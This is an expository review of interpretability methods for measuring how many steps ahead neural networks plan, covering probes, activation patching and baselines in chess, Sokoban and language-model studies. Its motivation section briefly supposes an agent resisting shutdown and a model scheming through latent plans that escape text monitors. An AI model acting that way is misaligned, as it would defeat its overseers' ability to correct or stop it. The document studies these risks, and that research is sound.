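# Methods for estimating how many steps ahead a neural network plans

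## What does it mean for a network to plan a given number of steps ahead?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs are useful. It takes an input such as a chess position or a stretch of text and returns a move or the next word. It computes this output in stages called layers. The first layer works on the input, and each later layer works on what the earlier ones produced. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. Nobody writes the rules that a forward pass follows, and the activations carry no labels, so only experiments can show whether a network picks a move by working out what would follow it. Researchers have tried three kinds of experiment: probes that read future actions or states from the activations, interventions that alter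 a predicted future move to see how the present choice responds, and behavioural tests that require a known depth of search.

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of network. The first is Leela, the network that proposes moves inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the engine's external search, so Leela had to choose each move in a single forward pass through 15 layers. The second, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The DRC is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one time step to the next, so it can keep developing a plan while the agent is already moving. The third kind is language models, which run one forward pass for each token (a word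 or piece of a word). They can also write a plan down, but the concern here is latent planning, which stays in the activations.

How far ahead a network plans matters for AI safety because some arguments about dangerous behaviour assume a long horizon. One such argument is that an agent with almost any goal would resist shutdown, since it can achieve nothing once it is off. To work this out while acting, the agent has to see that something it does now could prevent a later shutdown, and that the shutdown would stop it from reaching a goal that lies later still. An agent that considers only the next step cannot do this, though training could still teach it to resist if resisting had been rewarded before. Erik Jenner, who led the chess work, told the podcast host Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that people who study existential risk have long worried about models that plan internally,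 and that a general method for detecting such planning would be useful. He made only modest claims about how much the chess result itself reduces the risk. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) raise the further concern that a model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting whoever monitors its text.

### Plan, look-ahead and search

The two main studies of the DRC define their terms differently. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) call any sequence of future actions a plan, and they set two conditions for a network to causally represent its plan. Let z be the network's current activations, s some later state of the puzzle, and a the action the agent will take in that state. The prediction condition is that a simple model m, such as a logistic regression, can recover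 a from z and s, so that a ≈ m(z, s) on average over the steps to come. The causality condition is that if an experimenter edits z so that m gives a different action, the agent should go on to take that action.

Taufeeque and colleagues set a stricter standard for search. They say a network searches when it generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value.

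Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define a plan as a sequence of *potential* future actions, so a plan can be a route that the agent considers and then rejects. On their account, an agent plans if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. Taufeeque and colleagues require evaluation only for search. A network that holds one route in its activations and follows it without evaluating it therefore has a causally represented plan under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, but does not plan under Bush and colleagues'.

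This partly explains why the two groups describe the same architecture so differently. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance to a parallel search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, while Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that there is no explicit search. Bush and colleagues accept the agent's switch from a blocked route to another one as evidence of evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues required rival plans to be present at the same time and a mechanism for comparing their values, and they found neither.

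Look-ahead is the weaker notion, and most of the measurements concern it. A network looks ahead if its representations of future actions or states influence its present choice, whether it considers one line or several. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in this sense, and say they did not test whether it compares lines. Jenner told Filan that their result fits at least two procedures. The network might start from a promising checkmate and work back to the move that prepares it, or it might take candidate moves one at a time and evaluate each by its best follow-up.

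A horizon measures how many steps ahead a network looks, but not how many alternatives it considers. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, therefore distinguish how far ahead a planner's computation reaches from whether it considers several continuations before committing to one. A network could follow a single line for seven steps without considering an alternative, or weigh every option but look only two steps ahead.

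All of these definitions concern what a network does when it makes a decision. Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, also includes background planning, in which the agent uses a model of its world during training to improve its later behavior. Bush and colleagues exclude background planning. An agent trained with it can act well without looking ahead at all when it acts.

### Three horizons in a three-ply mate

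The planning horizon is the largest number of steps ahead that a network takes into account, through internal look-ahead, when it makes its current choice. Experiments measure three other quantities rather than the horizon itself, and a short puzzle in Jenner and colleagues' paper shows how the three differ.

White has one winning move, knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The line is three plies long, a ply being a single move by one player. Leela receives the position before the first of these moves. The knight move gives away a piece, and the rook move two plies later justifies it.

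The *encoded horizon* is how far ahead one can read future actions or states from a network's activations. To test whether it reaches the mating move, a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, on Leela's activations from thousands of other puzzles to predict the square on which the third ply ends. The researcher then runs the probe on activations from puzzles not used in training, including this one, and checks whether it predicts h4 for this puzzle. The probe's accuracy needs a baseline, since the probe might compute the answer itself rather than read it from the activations. Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on activations from a copy of Leela with random weights. Bush and colleagues, in Sokoban, compared their probes with probes given only the raw board.

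The *used horizon* is how far ahead an experimenter can show, by intervention, that represented actions or states affect the present choice. In this example, the researcher changes what the activations hold about the rook move and checks whether the preference for the knight move falls. One way to do this is activation patching, in which the researcher makes a second board that differs in one detail, such as a piece that prevents the mate, and runs the network on both. Partway through the run on the original board, the researcher replaces the activations for h4 with those from the altered board. If the network's probability for the knight move drops sharply, and patching most other squares has little effect, then information at h4 affected the decision. Showing that this information concerns the future rook move, and not some other fact about the square, requires a further argument.

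*Solved depth* is the greatest required search depth at which a network's answers beat chance or another stated threshold. One puzzle cannot establish it, because a random guess in a position with thirty legal moves finds the correct move one time in thirty. To test for a solved depth of three plies, a tester needs many three-ply mates, a threshold fixed in advance, and reason to think that no shallower cue reveals the first move. Jenner and colleagues faced the same difficulty in choosing puzzles, although they were not measuring solved depth. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, which makes a simple cue less likely but does not rule one out.

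These quantities can differ. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always continues the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but nobody would say that it plans. In their second example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the representation doesn't affect the next word, "is", which a model can produce without any information about the city. Hanna and Ameisen therefore use the term latent planning only when a representation both causes a later word and shapes the words leading up to it.

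Solved depth can also be smaller than the other two. A network might represent the mating line, use it to some extent, and still play another move because a learned preference outweighs it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines chess puzzles to find out whether look-ahead was missing or was present but overridden.

### Far-sighted behaviour without look-ahead

Noughts and crosses has 765 essentially different positions, counting rotations and reflections as the same, so a person could list them all with a best reply to each. A player who follows the list never loses. On the empty board, the list gives a move that a search through all nine plies could also choose, so someone judging only by the moves might conclude that the player looks nine plies ahead, when the player only looks up the position. Chess has similar tables, called endgame tablebases, for positions with few pieces.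 Programmers build them by working backwards from checkmate, so the extensive calculation is finished before the game begins. For every position, the table gives the result under perfect play and the number of moves needed to reach it.

No table could cover every chess position, but a network can learn rules of thumb that each apply to many positions. Jenner and colleagues mention the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A fork is often a good move because of what happens next, but a network could recognize it from where the pieces currently stand.

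A learned value function is a subtler case. It assigns each situation or action a single number, the total reward that has tended to follow. That number can reflect distant events, but it does not contain the steps that lead to them. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, gave 100 people a task that shows the difference. Each player sails to one of two islands and picks one of two boats there. At the start, the boats on island A yield treasure with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15, and those on island B with probabilities 0.675 and 0.325. Between voyages, single boats appear at the player's home, so the player can learn without sailing that a boat's probability of yielding treasure has changed.

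Three hypothetical agents have learned to take the better boat on each island. The first stores a value for each island and revises it only after sailing there. The second uses what psychologists call a successor representation. It stores which boat it usually ends up at from each island and multiplies this record by the boats' current payoffs to get the island's value. The third works through the choice step by step and takes the better boat's current payoff as the island's value. The table gives the value each agent would put on the two islands just after the payoffs change, when it has learned the new payoffs at home but has not sailed again.

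| Situation | Stored island values | Successor representation | Step-by-step calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | A 0.85, B 0.675: picks A | A 0.85, B 0.675: picks A | A 0.85, B 0.675: picks A |
| The two better boats swap payoffs, and so do the two worse ones | A 0.85, B 0.675: picks A, wrongly | A 0.675, B 0.85: picks B | A 0.675, B 0.85: picks B |
| The two boats on each island swap payoffs | A 0.85, B 0.675: picks A, by luck | A 0.15, B 0.325: picks B, wrongly | A 0.85, B 0.675: picks A |

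Before the change, nobody could tell the agents apart by their choice of island, although only the last agent considers what it will do when it gets there. (Kahn and Daw's human players behaved like a mixture of the second and third agents.) The same problem arises in practice with the DRC, which was trained by model-free reinforcement learning. This method gives an agent no explicit model of the world to plan with, and the DRC's output includes a value estimate. The DRC could in principle have played Sokoban well using only stored values and heuristics, so Bush and colleagues thought it necessary to look inside the network.

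### What counts as a step

Different fields measure a planning horizon in different units. In chess the unit is usually the ply, but the terms are used inconsistently. Jenner and colleagues write "move" where chess players say "ply" or "half-move". Their three-move puzzle is what a chess player calls a mate in two, because only two of the three plies belong to White. The mating move is the third ply of the line and comes two plies after the present choice, so the same finding can be accurately described with either a two or a three. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela can process information about board states up to seven moves ahead, which is seven plies if a move is one player's turn and fourteen if it is a turn by each.

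It is also unclear whether a forced reply should count as a step. If Black has only one legal reply, the network has no choice to make at the second ply, so a three-ply line may contain only one decision after the current move.

In Sokoban the usual unit is one action, a movement by one square. Taufeeque and colleagues find that the DRC's plan predicts its behaviour about 50 actions in advance. This isn't comparable to looking 50 moves ahead in chess, because walking ten squares to get behind a box takes ten actions but perhaps only one decision, and the standard levels have only four boxes. Steps of computation should be counted separately from steps of the plan. The DRC in both studies has three layers and runs through them three times for every action, and experimenters can also give it thinking steps, extra time steps in which it computes without acting. Layers, passes and thinking steps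 are not steps of the plan, and one layer of Leela likewise need not correspond to one ply.

Counting tokens can overstate how many steps ahead a language model plans. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, recount an earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents candidate rhyme words at the end of a couplet's first line, six tokens before it writes the rhyme. The model may have chosen only the final word by then, leaving the words between open. A longer line or a tokeniser that cuts words into smaller pieces would raise the count to eight or ten without any more planning.

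The successor representation shows why converting everything into one unit cannot solve this problem. It predicts states several steps ahead in one jump, without recording the order of events in between. A network could likewise represent where a box will end up without representing the pushes that move it there. Saying that such a network "plans twenty steps ahead" would give the correct distance but wrongly suggest that the network worked out each step. Reports of a horizon should therefore give the unit and, where possible, the number of separate choices within that distance.

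A network's planning horizon, unlike its number of layers, varies with the input, so researchers who report a horizon should also state which inputs they used. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues find that the horizon in language models depends on the task, and Cruz finds that Leela's look-ahead varies strongly with the chess position.

### Lower and upper bounds

If a test for planning n steps ahead rarely gives a positive result without such planning, a positive result shows that the network's planning horizon is at least n. This holds even if the test misses most cases of such planning. A negative result shows that the horizon is below n only if the test would have detected planning n steps ahead if it were present.

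When a test is insensitive but rarely gives false positives, a positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. Let s be the probability of a positive result when the network does plan n steps ahead, and f the probability of a positive result when it does not. A positive result multiplies the odds of planning by s/f, and a negative one multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f). If s = 0.3, f = 0.05 and the initial probability of planning is 50%, a positive result raises that probability to 86%, while a negative result lowers it only to 42%. For a negative result to lower it to 5%, s would have to be about 0.95. Researchers seldom know s, because they have few networks whose true planning horizon they already know.

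Whether a bound is sound also depends on which quantity it is meant to bound. A successful probe gives a lower bound only on the encoded horizon, not the used horizon, since, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, a probe can read information that the network never uses. A successful intervention gives a lower bound on the used horizon, provided that the edit changed the represented future and did not simply damage the network. Correct answers to deep puzzles give a lower bound on the solved depth, but they bound the planning horizon only if the tester has ruled out stored answers and shallow cues.

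The choice of inputs also matters. The planning horizon is a maximum, so convincing evidence from one set of positions is enough for a lower bound. Jenner and colleagues call their result an existence proof and do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. An upper bound must either cover positions that nobody tested or be limited to a stated class of positions.

Negative results also depend on assumptions about where a plan would be and what form it would take. Nainani and colleagues list theirs, including that a model planning a later word must show features related to that word when it computes the very next token. If a model stored its plan some other way, their procedure would report no planning. Something similar happened in Sokoban, where Bush and colleagues could check it. They trained probes to predict the action that their DRC agent would take one to ten steps later. Each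 probe had 10,240 parameters and used a whole layer of activations, yet these probes only slightly outperformed probes given just the raw board. Probes with 160 parameters, each using the same layer's activations at a single square, did well at predicting from which side the agent would next enter that square, or which way it would next push a box off it. The agent's activations represent its future actions by location, so probes trained to predict them by time step mostly missed them. Bush and colleagues justifiably concluded that the agent does not plan by listing its actions in order. If they had run only the larger probes, they might have estimated its planning horizon as close to zero.

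## What can a probe for future actions or states tell us about the horizon?

Probing measures the encoded horizon. It takes the least work of the three methods because the researcher only records the network's activations and does not interfere with its computation. It produces a curve showing how well the probe predicts actions or states one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. Turning this curve into a horizon requires several choices, each of which can change the estimate.

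### From activations to an accuracy curve

The researcher runs the network through many episodes, such as puzzle levels or passages of text, and records its activations at every step. The researcher then labels each recording with what happened n steps later. For n = 3, the activations from step 12 are labelled with the action from step 15. The label normally comes from the network's own later behaviour rather than the best solution, because the network may have been planning a mistake.

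The next task is to train a separate probe for each n. Let h be the list of activations at one step. A linear probe gives action k the probability

p(k | h) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ),

which researchers usually shorten to softmax(Wh + b). Each action has its own list of weights, wₖ, and its own constant, bₖ. The weighted sum of the activations gives the action a score, and the softmax turns all the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the weights and constants to raise the probability of the correct labels, and leaves the network itself unchanged. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use this formula on language models, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible "action".

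Researchers must test the probe on episodes that were not in its training data. Neighbouring steps of a Sokoban level have nearly the same board and future, so with a random split of steps, a probe could score well by memorising levels. Bush and colleagues trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 others from a separate set of levels. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), which studies language-model agents, divides 80 tasks into five groups and tests each probe on a group of 16 left out of its training. Plotting test accuracy against n gives one curve for each layer of the network.

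Most researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one might do the planning itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve everything in the input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. They trained probes on the language model ELMo to identify each word's part of speech. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a probe with one hidden layer 97.3%. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. The linear probe scored 71.2% and the larger one 92.8%. Because the larger probe could memorise most of the random labels, its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

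A researcher can also limit what the probe can work out for itself. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes, and trained a decoder to predict its next ten actions from its activations. The decoder had to output all ten at once, so it could not use its guess at the fourth action to guess the fifth. They also compared decoders with one, two and four layers, and the two-layer one did best overall. They argue that the four-layer decoder should have done best if the decoders were solving the maze themselves. But it may have overfitted, since they had only 3,000 training trajectories, and this weakens their argument.

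### Which future to predict

The obvious label for a probe is the action a fixed number of steps ahead, which gives a horizon directly in steps. But the probe must then get the timing exactly right. If the agent pauses once, every action after that is delayed by one step, and a probe that correctly decoded the route will get many of those actions wrong.

Labelling by place avoids this. Bush and colleagues label each square of a Sokoban board with the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, or "never" if it will not. A pause doesn't change these labels. They chose to label single squares because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours, which makes plans about single squares more natural than plans about whole boards. The labels don't specify how many actions ahead each step will happen, so getting a horizon in actions requires sorting the test squares by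 how long the agent actually took to reach them. "Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe that always gave it would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore report macro F1, a score that gives each direction the same weight as "never".

A probe for the full future state has to predict much more, and its score is harder to interpret. Most squares on a Sokoban board are unchanged after twenty actions, so a probe that copied the present board would get most of them right. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried to predict a language model's entire last-layer activations several tokens ahead, and the error was about the same at every distance. They use an example to show why such errors mislead. Let X be a random number between 0 and 10. One target is always 0, and another equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that receives X predicts the first target perfectly and the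 second badly, though only the second depends on X. The error partly measures how much the target varies, so researchers should at least compare it with the error of the best constant guess.

The last option is the length of the remaining solution. A network could represent this single number, such as "about thirty steps to go", without representing any of the steps, much as a value function does. Arghal and colleagues' decoder usually missed the exact length of a trajectory but came close. The timing of the probe also matters. *LARFT* (2026), which studies how well language models keep to a requested length, probes for the length of a response at its first token and again at its last. Only the early reading can be evidence of a plan, because by the last token a running count would be enough to predict the length.

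### A corridor that fools the probe

Suppose an agent is in an L-shaped corridor that runs east for 1 to 20 squares, with each length equally likely, and then turns north. The agent goes east unless a wall blocks it, in which case it goes north. Its choice depends only on the adjacent square, so it does not look ahead. But its network receives the whole map, with the corner marked 1 and every other square marked 0, and the network's activations contain a copy of that map.

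The agent's action ten steps from now will be north if the corner is at most ten squares away, and east otherwise. A linear probe can predict this with perfect accuracy by giving the ten squares nearest the corner a positive weight and the ten furthest a negative one. Someone who saw only this score might conclude that the agent plans ten steps ahead. The table shows the usual baselines, what each is meant to rule out, and how each would score here.

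| Baseline | How to build it | What a gain over it rules out | Score in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label frequencies | Always guess the commonest action at that distance | The probe only learned which actions are common | 50% |
| Raw input | Train the same probe on the map | A simple function of the input predicts the future equally well | 100% |
| Untrained network | Train the same probe on activations from a copy with random weights | The architecture alone makes the future readable | About 100% |
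| Control task | Give each map a random action and train the same probe on those labels | The probe memorised an answer for each input | 100% |

The probe beats the frequency baseline but not the other three, so only those three reveal the problem. With small changes to the corridor, the probe would beat them too. Suppose the corridor also has ten floor tiles, each black or white at random. There are now 20,480 possible maps, far too many for a linear probe to memorise a random action for each, so its score on the control task falls to around 50%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the real score and the control score *selectivity*, and here it would be about 50 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property being probed. In this example, the activations encode the corner's position, but the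 agent still has no plan.

The raw-input baseline fails in a similar way if the agent's input is a photograph of the corridor instead of a map. A linear probe can hardly find a corner in raw pixels, and a random network may not help it much. A trained network that detects corners would make the same prediction easy. The probe would then beat every baseline in the table, even though the network had only learned to detect corners in its current input. A gain over these baselines shows that training made the future easier to predict from the network's activations. It doesn't show that the network represents this information *as* the future, which usually takes an intervention to test.

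A probe's failure to beat the raw-input baseline is also poor evidence against planning. An agent that planned its route through the plain corridor would produce the same scores as the one that did not. Testing on inputs whose future a simple probe cannot predict from the input alone avoids this problem.

A probe may also predict future actions from elapsed time alone, because agents tend to act differently early and late in a task. *Plans Fade Fast* therefore compares its probe with a predictor that receives only the number of steps taken. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) instead trains a control probe after shuffling the correct labels among examples from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so the control can learn only what is typical of each position. All 50 probes in its main results beat this control.

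One weakness of control tasks is that they assume success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because a prompt-based probe, which had looked highly selective in other tests, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. A low selectivity score may therefore not mean that the probe learned the task on its own.

### Where to cut the curve

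Accuracy usually declines gradually as the probe predicts further ahead, so the reported horizon depends on the accuracy threshold the researcher chooses. The invented results below are for an agent with four possible actions.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (%) | 98 | 94 | 91 | 84 | 74 | 64 | 55 | 47 | 41 | 36 |
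| Raw-input baseline (%) | 60 | 50 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 35 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Gain (points) | 38 | 44 | 47 | 44 | 36 | 28 | 20 | 13 | 7 | 2 |

For the same network, the estimated horizon depends on the rule used. One rule takes the furthest distance at which the probe's accuracy is more than two standard errors above the baseline, which gives nine steps with 500 test positions. A second takes the furthest distance at which the gain over the baseline is at least half its largest value. The largest gain is 47 points, so the cutoff is 23.5 points and the horizon is six steps. A third requires at least 90% accuracy, which gives three steps.

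Each rule involves further choices. The horizon under the first rule grows with the size of the test set, because a larger test can detect a smaller gain. With 200 positions it would be eight steps, and with 100,000 it would be ten. The second rule would give seven steps if the threshold were half of the gain at step one instead of half of the largest gain. The 90% rule ignores the baseline, so the corridor agent would pass it at ten steps. The first rule is the right one for a lower bound on the encoded horizon, provided that the baseline is strong. The 90% rule suits someone who wants to forecast what an agent will do. In either case, the full curve is more informative than the number.

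The estimated horizon can depend heavily on the accuracy standard, as Arghal and colleagues' results show. They count a prediction as correct only if every action up to that point is right, and compare it with random guessing among four actions. Using activations from just before the model began its written reasoning, the two-layer decoder got the first seven actions right in 3.8% of cases, compared with 0.006% for random guessing. The encoded horizon is therefore at least seven actions if the decoder only has to beat random guessing, but zero if it has to reach 50% accuracy, since it got even the first action right only 41.5% of the time.

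However, the comparison with random guessing makes the decoder look better than it is. On an open grid, a decoder that had only the rough direction of the goal could choose at random between two actions, say down and right, and would get seven in a row right 0.8% of the time. Arghal and colleagues show that the activations contain the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, so some of the decoder's success may be due to the corridor problem again. The all-or-nothing score, on the other hand, makes the horizon look short. A decoder that was right 70% of the time at each step, independently, would get seven in a row right only 8% of the time.

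### Reading future tokens in language models

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an early study, took the activations of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, at a single token and layer, and tried to predict the next four tokens the model would write. Linear probes did only moderately well. It worked better to transplant the activations into a run of the same model on another prompt, optimised to make the model write out the coming text. At the best layers, this method predicted tokens beyond the next one with more than 48% accuracy. A baseline that used only the frequencies of word pairs reached 20.1% for the token after next.

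That baseline is weak because it lacks the several hundred tokens of context that the activations reflect. Pal and colleagues also used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. In their example, "Madison Square Garden is located in" leads to "New" and then "York", and a model can encode "York" early simply because the phrase is common. Their study showed that activations contain information about later tokens, but not that the model took those tokens into account when choosing the first one.

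Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied Qwen3-32B and a seven-billion-parameter model, both of which reason in writing before they answer. They had trained the smaller model on the test tasks by reinforcement learning, hoping it would show internal planning at its strongest. The twelve tasks ranged from general-knowledge questions to puzzles that need many explicit steps. The researchers used the activations at each token of the written reasoning to predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning. Their nonlinear probe passes the activations through a bottleneck of 256 numbers, then uses the model's own output layer to predict tokens and answers.

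In the Parity task, a model must determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. One counting step before the end, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. After the last count, the probability was 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. The negative result before the last count is more convincing than most because there is separate evidence that the model had no early answer for the probe to detect. When Xu and colleagues made Qwen3-32B answer without written reasoning, it got 46.8% of the Parity problems right.

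The results on general-knowledge tasks are less clear. The probe could often predict the answer on these tasks from the first few tokens of reasoning, but less accurately than the model could answer when it had to answer immediately. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a vague impression and not the product of a plan. But if the model can find the better answer without written reasoning, it may also find it before it starts to reason, and the probe may be missing it.

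For upcoming text, the smaller model's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. Predictions stayed accurate further ahead in Parity and in Cycle, a task about tracing paths through a graph. The written reasoning in those tasks follows a fixed pattern, so a probe can predict it further ahead whether or not the model plans more.

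The length predictions include a real case similar to the corridor example. In Parity, and in a task about sums of number sequences, the probe predicted the length of the smaller model's reasoning well from the start. Xu and colleagues noticed that in both tasks the reasoning gets longer as the input does, and the model can detect input length without planning. In Cycle, the length of the reasoning depends on the distance between two points in the graph, which is much harder to determine from the input, and the probe's predictions were unreliable. The natural baseline would be a regression on input length alone, and only the probe's accuracy beyond that baseline could count as evidence of a plan.

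Xu and colleagues call the models' planning horizon "myopic". Their results support this for final answers in tasks like Parity. For the reasoning itself, the results give only a lower bound on the encoded horizon, of about two tokens under a 50% rule.

### Measuring shared information instead of accuracy

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues wanted to avoid training a probe to predict the future at all. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

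I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero when A and B are independent. In their study, A summarises the model's activations over the prompt, in all layers but the last, and B summarises its last-layer activations at a later token. Both are far too large to compare directly. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore trained a compression network that reduces A to one of 256 codes and B to one of 64, then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. They divided the results by the largest value in the same experiment to get *normalised* mutual information.

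One study trained models the size of GPT-3 Small on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar, where mostly local rules decide what may come next. The normalised mutual information between current and later activations fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the second, the model received the connections of a graph in random order and had to write a path of four or six points from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The mutual information stayed high along the path. For four-point paths, the prompt's activations shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first, as expected if the model worked backwards from the goal.

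When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained ordinary probes on a larger model for the grammar task, the probes clearly beat random guessing only for the very next token. Mutual information gave a more gradual curve, but even an exact measurement of it could not distinguish a plan from a copy of the prompt. A model computes its activations from the prompt, so they cannot contain more information about the later text than the prompt does, and a network that merely copied its prompt would reach that maximum.

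Compressing the activations to 256 codes makes the measure more useful because it preserves only the broadest differences between them, but these may be differences between prompts rather than plans. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and compare values only within a task. Their result is good evidence that the dependence on the prompt extends further in path-finding than in the grammar, but it does not show how many tokens ahead either model plans.

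### Why probes make the horizon look short

A probe trained on the wrong label can miss a plan almost completely, as the fixed-offset probes did in Sokoban. A probe can also fail because the network stores the future in a form that the probe cannot read. Pal and colleagues' transplant method recovered much more from the same activations than their linear probes did. At layer 14, when the last token was a lower-case word, it predicted the token after next 51.9% of the time, against 26.4% for the better linear probe. For Leela, researchers used a bilinear probe, which multiplies activations from pairs of squares.

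A linear probe can fail even when the network encodes the information linearly. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict what each square of a maze contained. On 11 × 11 mazes, a probe with a hidden layer was 75.7% accurate and a linear one 39.1%, so they inferred that the encoding was non-linear. But each probe's input was the activations concatenated with the coordinates of one square. A linear probe can only add the contributions of the two, so the activations shift its scores by the same amount for every square in the maze. It could not have located the goal even if the activations encoded the goal's coordinates linearly. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

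The estimated horizon depends as much on the layer and position probed as on the probe itself. In GPT-J, probes predicted the immediate next token best from the last layer and later tokens best from the middle layers, so probing only the last layer would give a shorter estimate. In Arghal and colleagues' mazes, probes predicted the first four actions better from activations at the end of the model's written reasoning, and later actions better from activations before the reasoning began. In rhyming couplets, Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme far better from activations at the line break than at the words after it.

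Averaging over easy inputs is the remaining cause of underestimates, because most text needs little planning. Ma and Rui first trained probes on general text and found that, eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, the same kind of probe did much better. If they had tested only general text, they would have put the encoded horizon below eight tokens. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their Sokoban probes on hard levels because an agent can solve many simple levels without a long plan.

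The average can also hide changes within an episode. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two language models for 60 random guesses at people's heights, and used regression to predict later guesses from earlier activations. Overall, predictability dropped steeply with distance. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or about three guesses, it rose as the list went on, until the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model and almost all of it in the other. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that planning grows stronger as a model reads more of its own output. The evidence is thin, because each regression used thousands of activations to fit only 69 sequences, and they describe no test on held-out sequences. The models also always chose the most likely next token, which often leads to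 repetition, and a repeating list is easy to predict even if the model isn't planning.

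## How long are the plans inside a Sokoban-playing network?

Sokoban is a good test of planning because the effect of a mistake may only appear thirty moves later. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there. Both main studies use levels from Boxoban, a public collection. Each level has an 8 × 8 playable area, four boxes and four targets. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues used, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 point for each box it puts on a target and gains 10 for finishing the level.

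Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the DRC in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They inferred that it plans because it learned from relatively little data, coped well with unfamiliar levels, and solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. They took its success on unfamiliar levels as evidence because a simple function can hardly store accurate predictions for every possible layout, whereas a planner can work them out for the current layout. But a large set of good rules of thumb might also work on new levels, so later researchers looked inside the network.

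Most of them studied DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs through them three times per action. Each run is called a *tick*. Each layer's activations form a grid that matches the board, with a list of numbers for every square. A layer updates each square mainly from the 3 × 3 block of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. This gives the network a natural place to store information about each square. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their copy for two billion steps, and it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps, and it solved 97.3% of ordinary test levels.

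### Two labels, two answers

Bush and colleagues trained whole-layer probes to predict the action one to ten steps ahead, but these barely beat a baseline that used the raw board. Their single-square probes did far better. For box pushes, these probes reached a macro F1 of 0.93 at the second layer, compared with 0.25 for a probe given only the raw contents of the square and 0.52 for one also given the contents of the eight surrounding squares.

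Bush and colleagues then drew the predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows mostly joined into routes from particular boxes to particular targets, and they often formed a complete solution very early in the level. Mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route, were more common in the arrows for the agent's own walking than in those for box pushes, and the agent almost always corrected them within a few steps.

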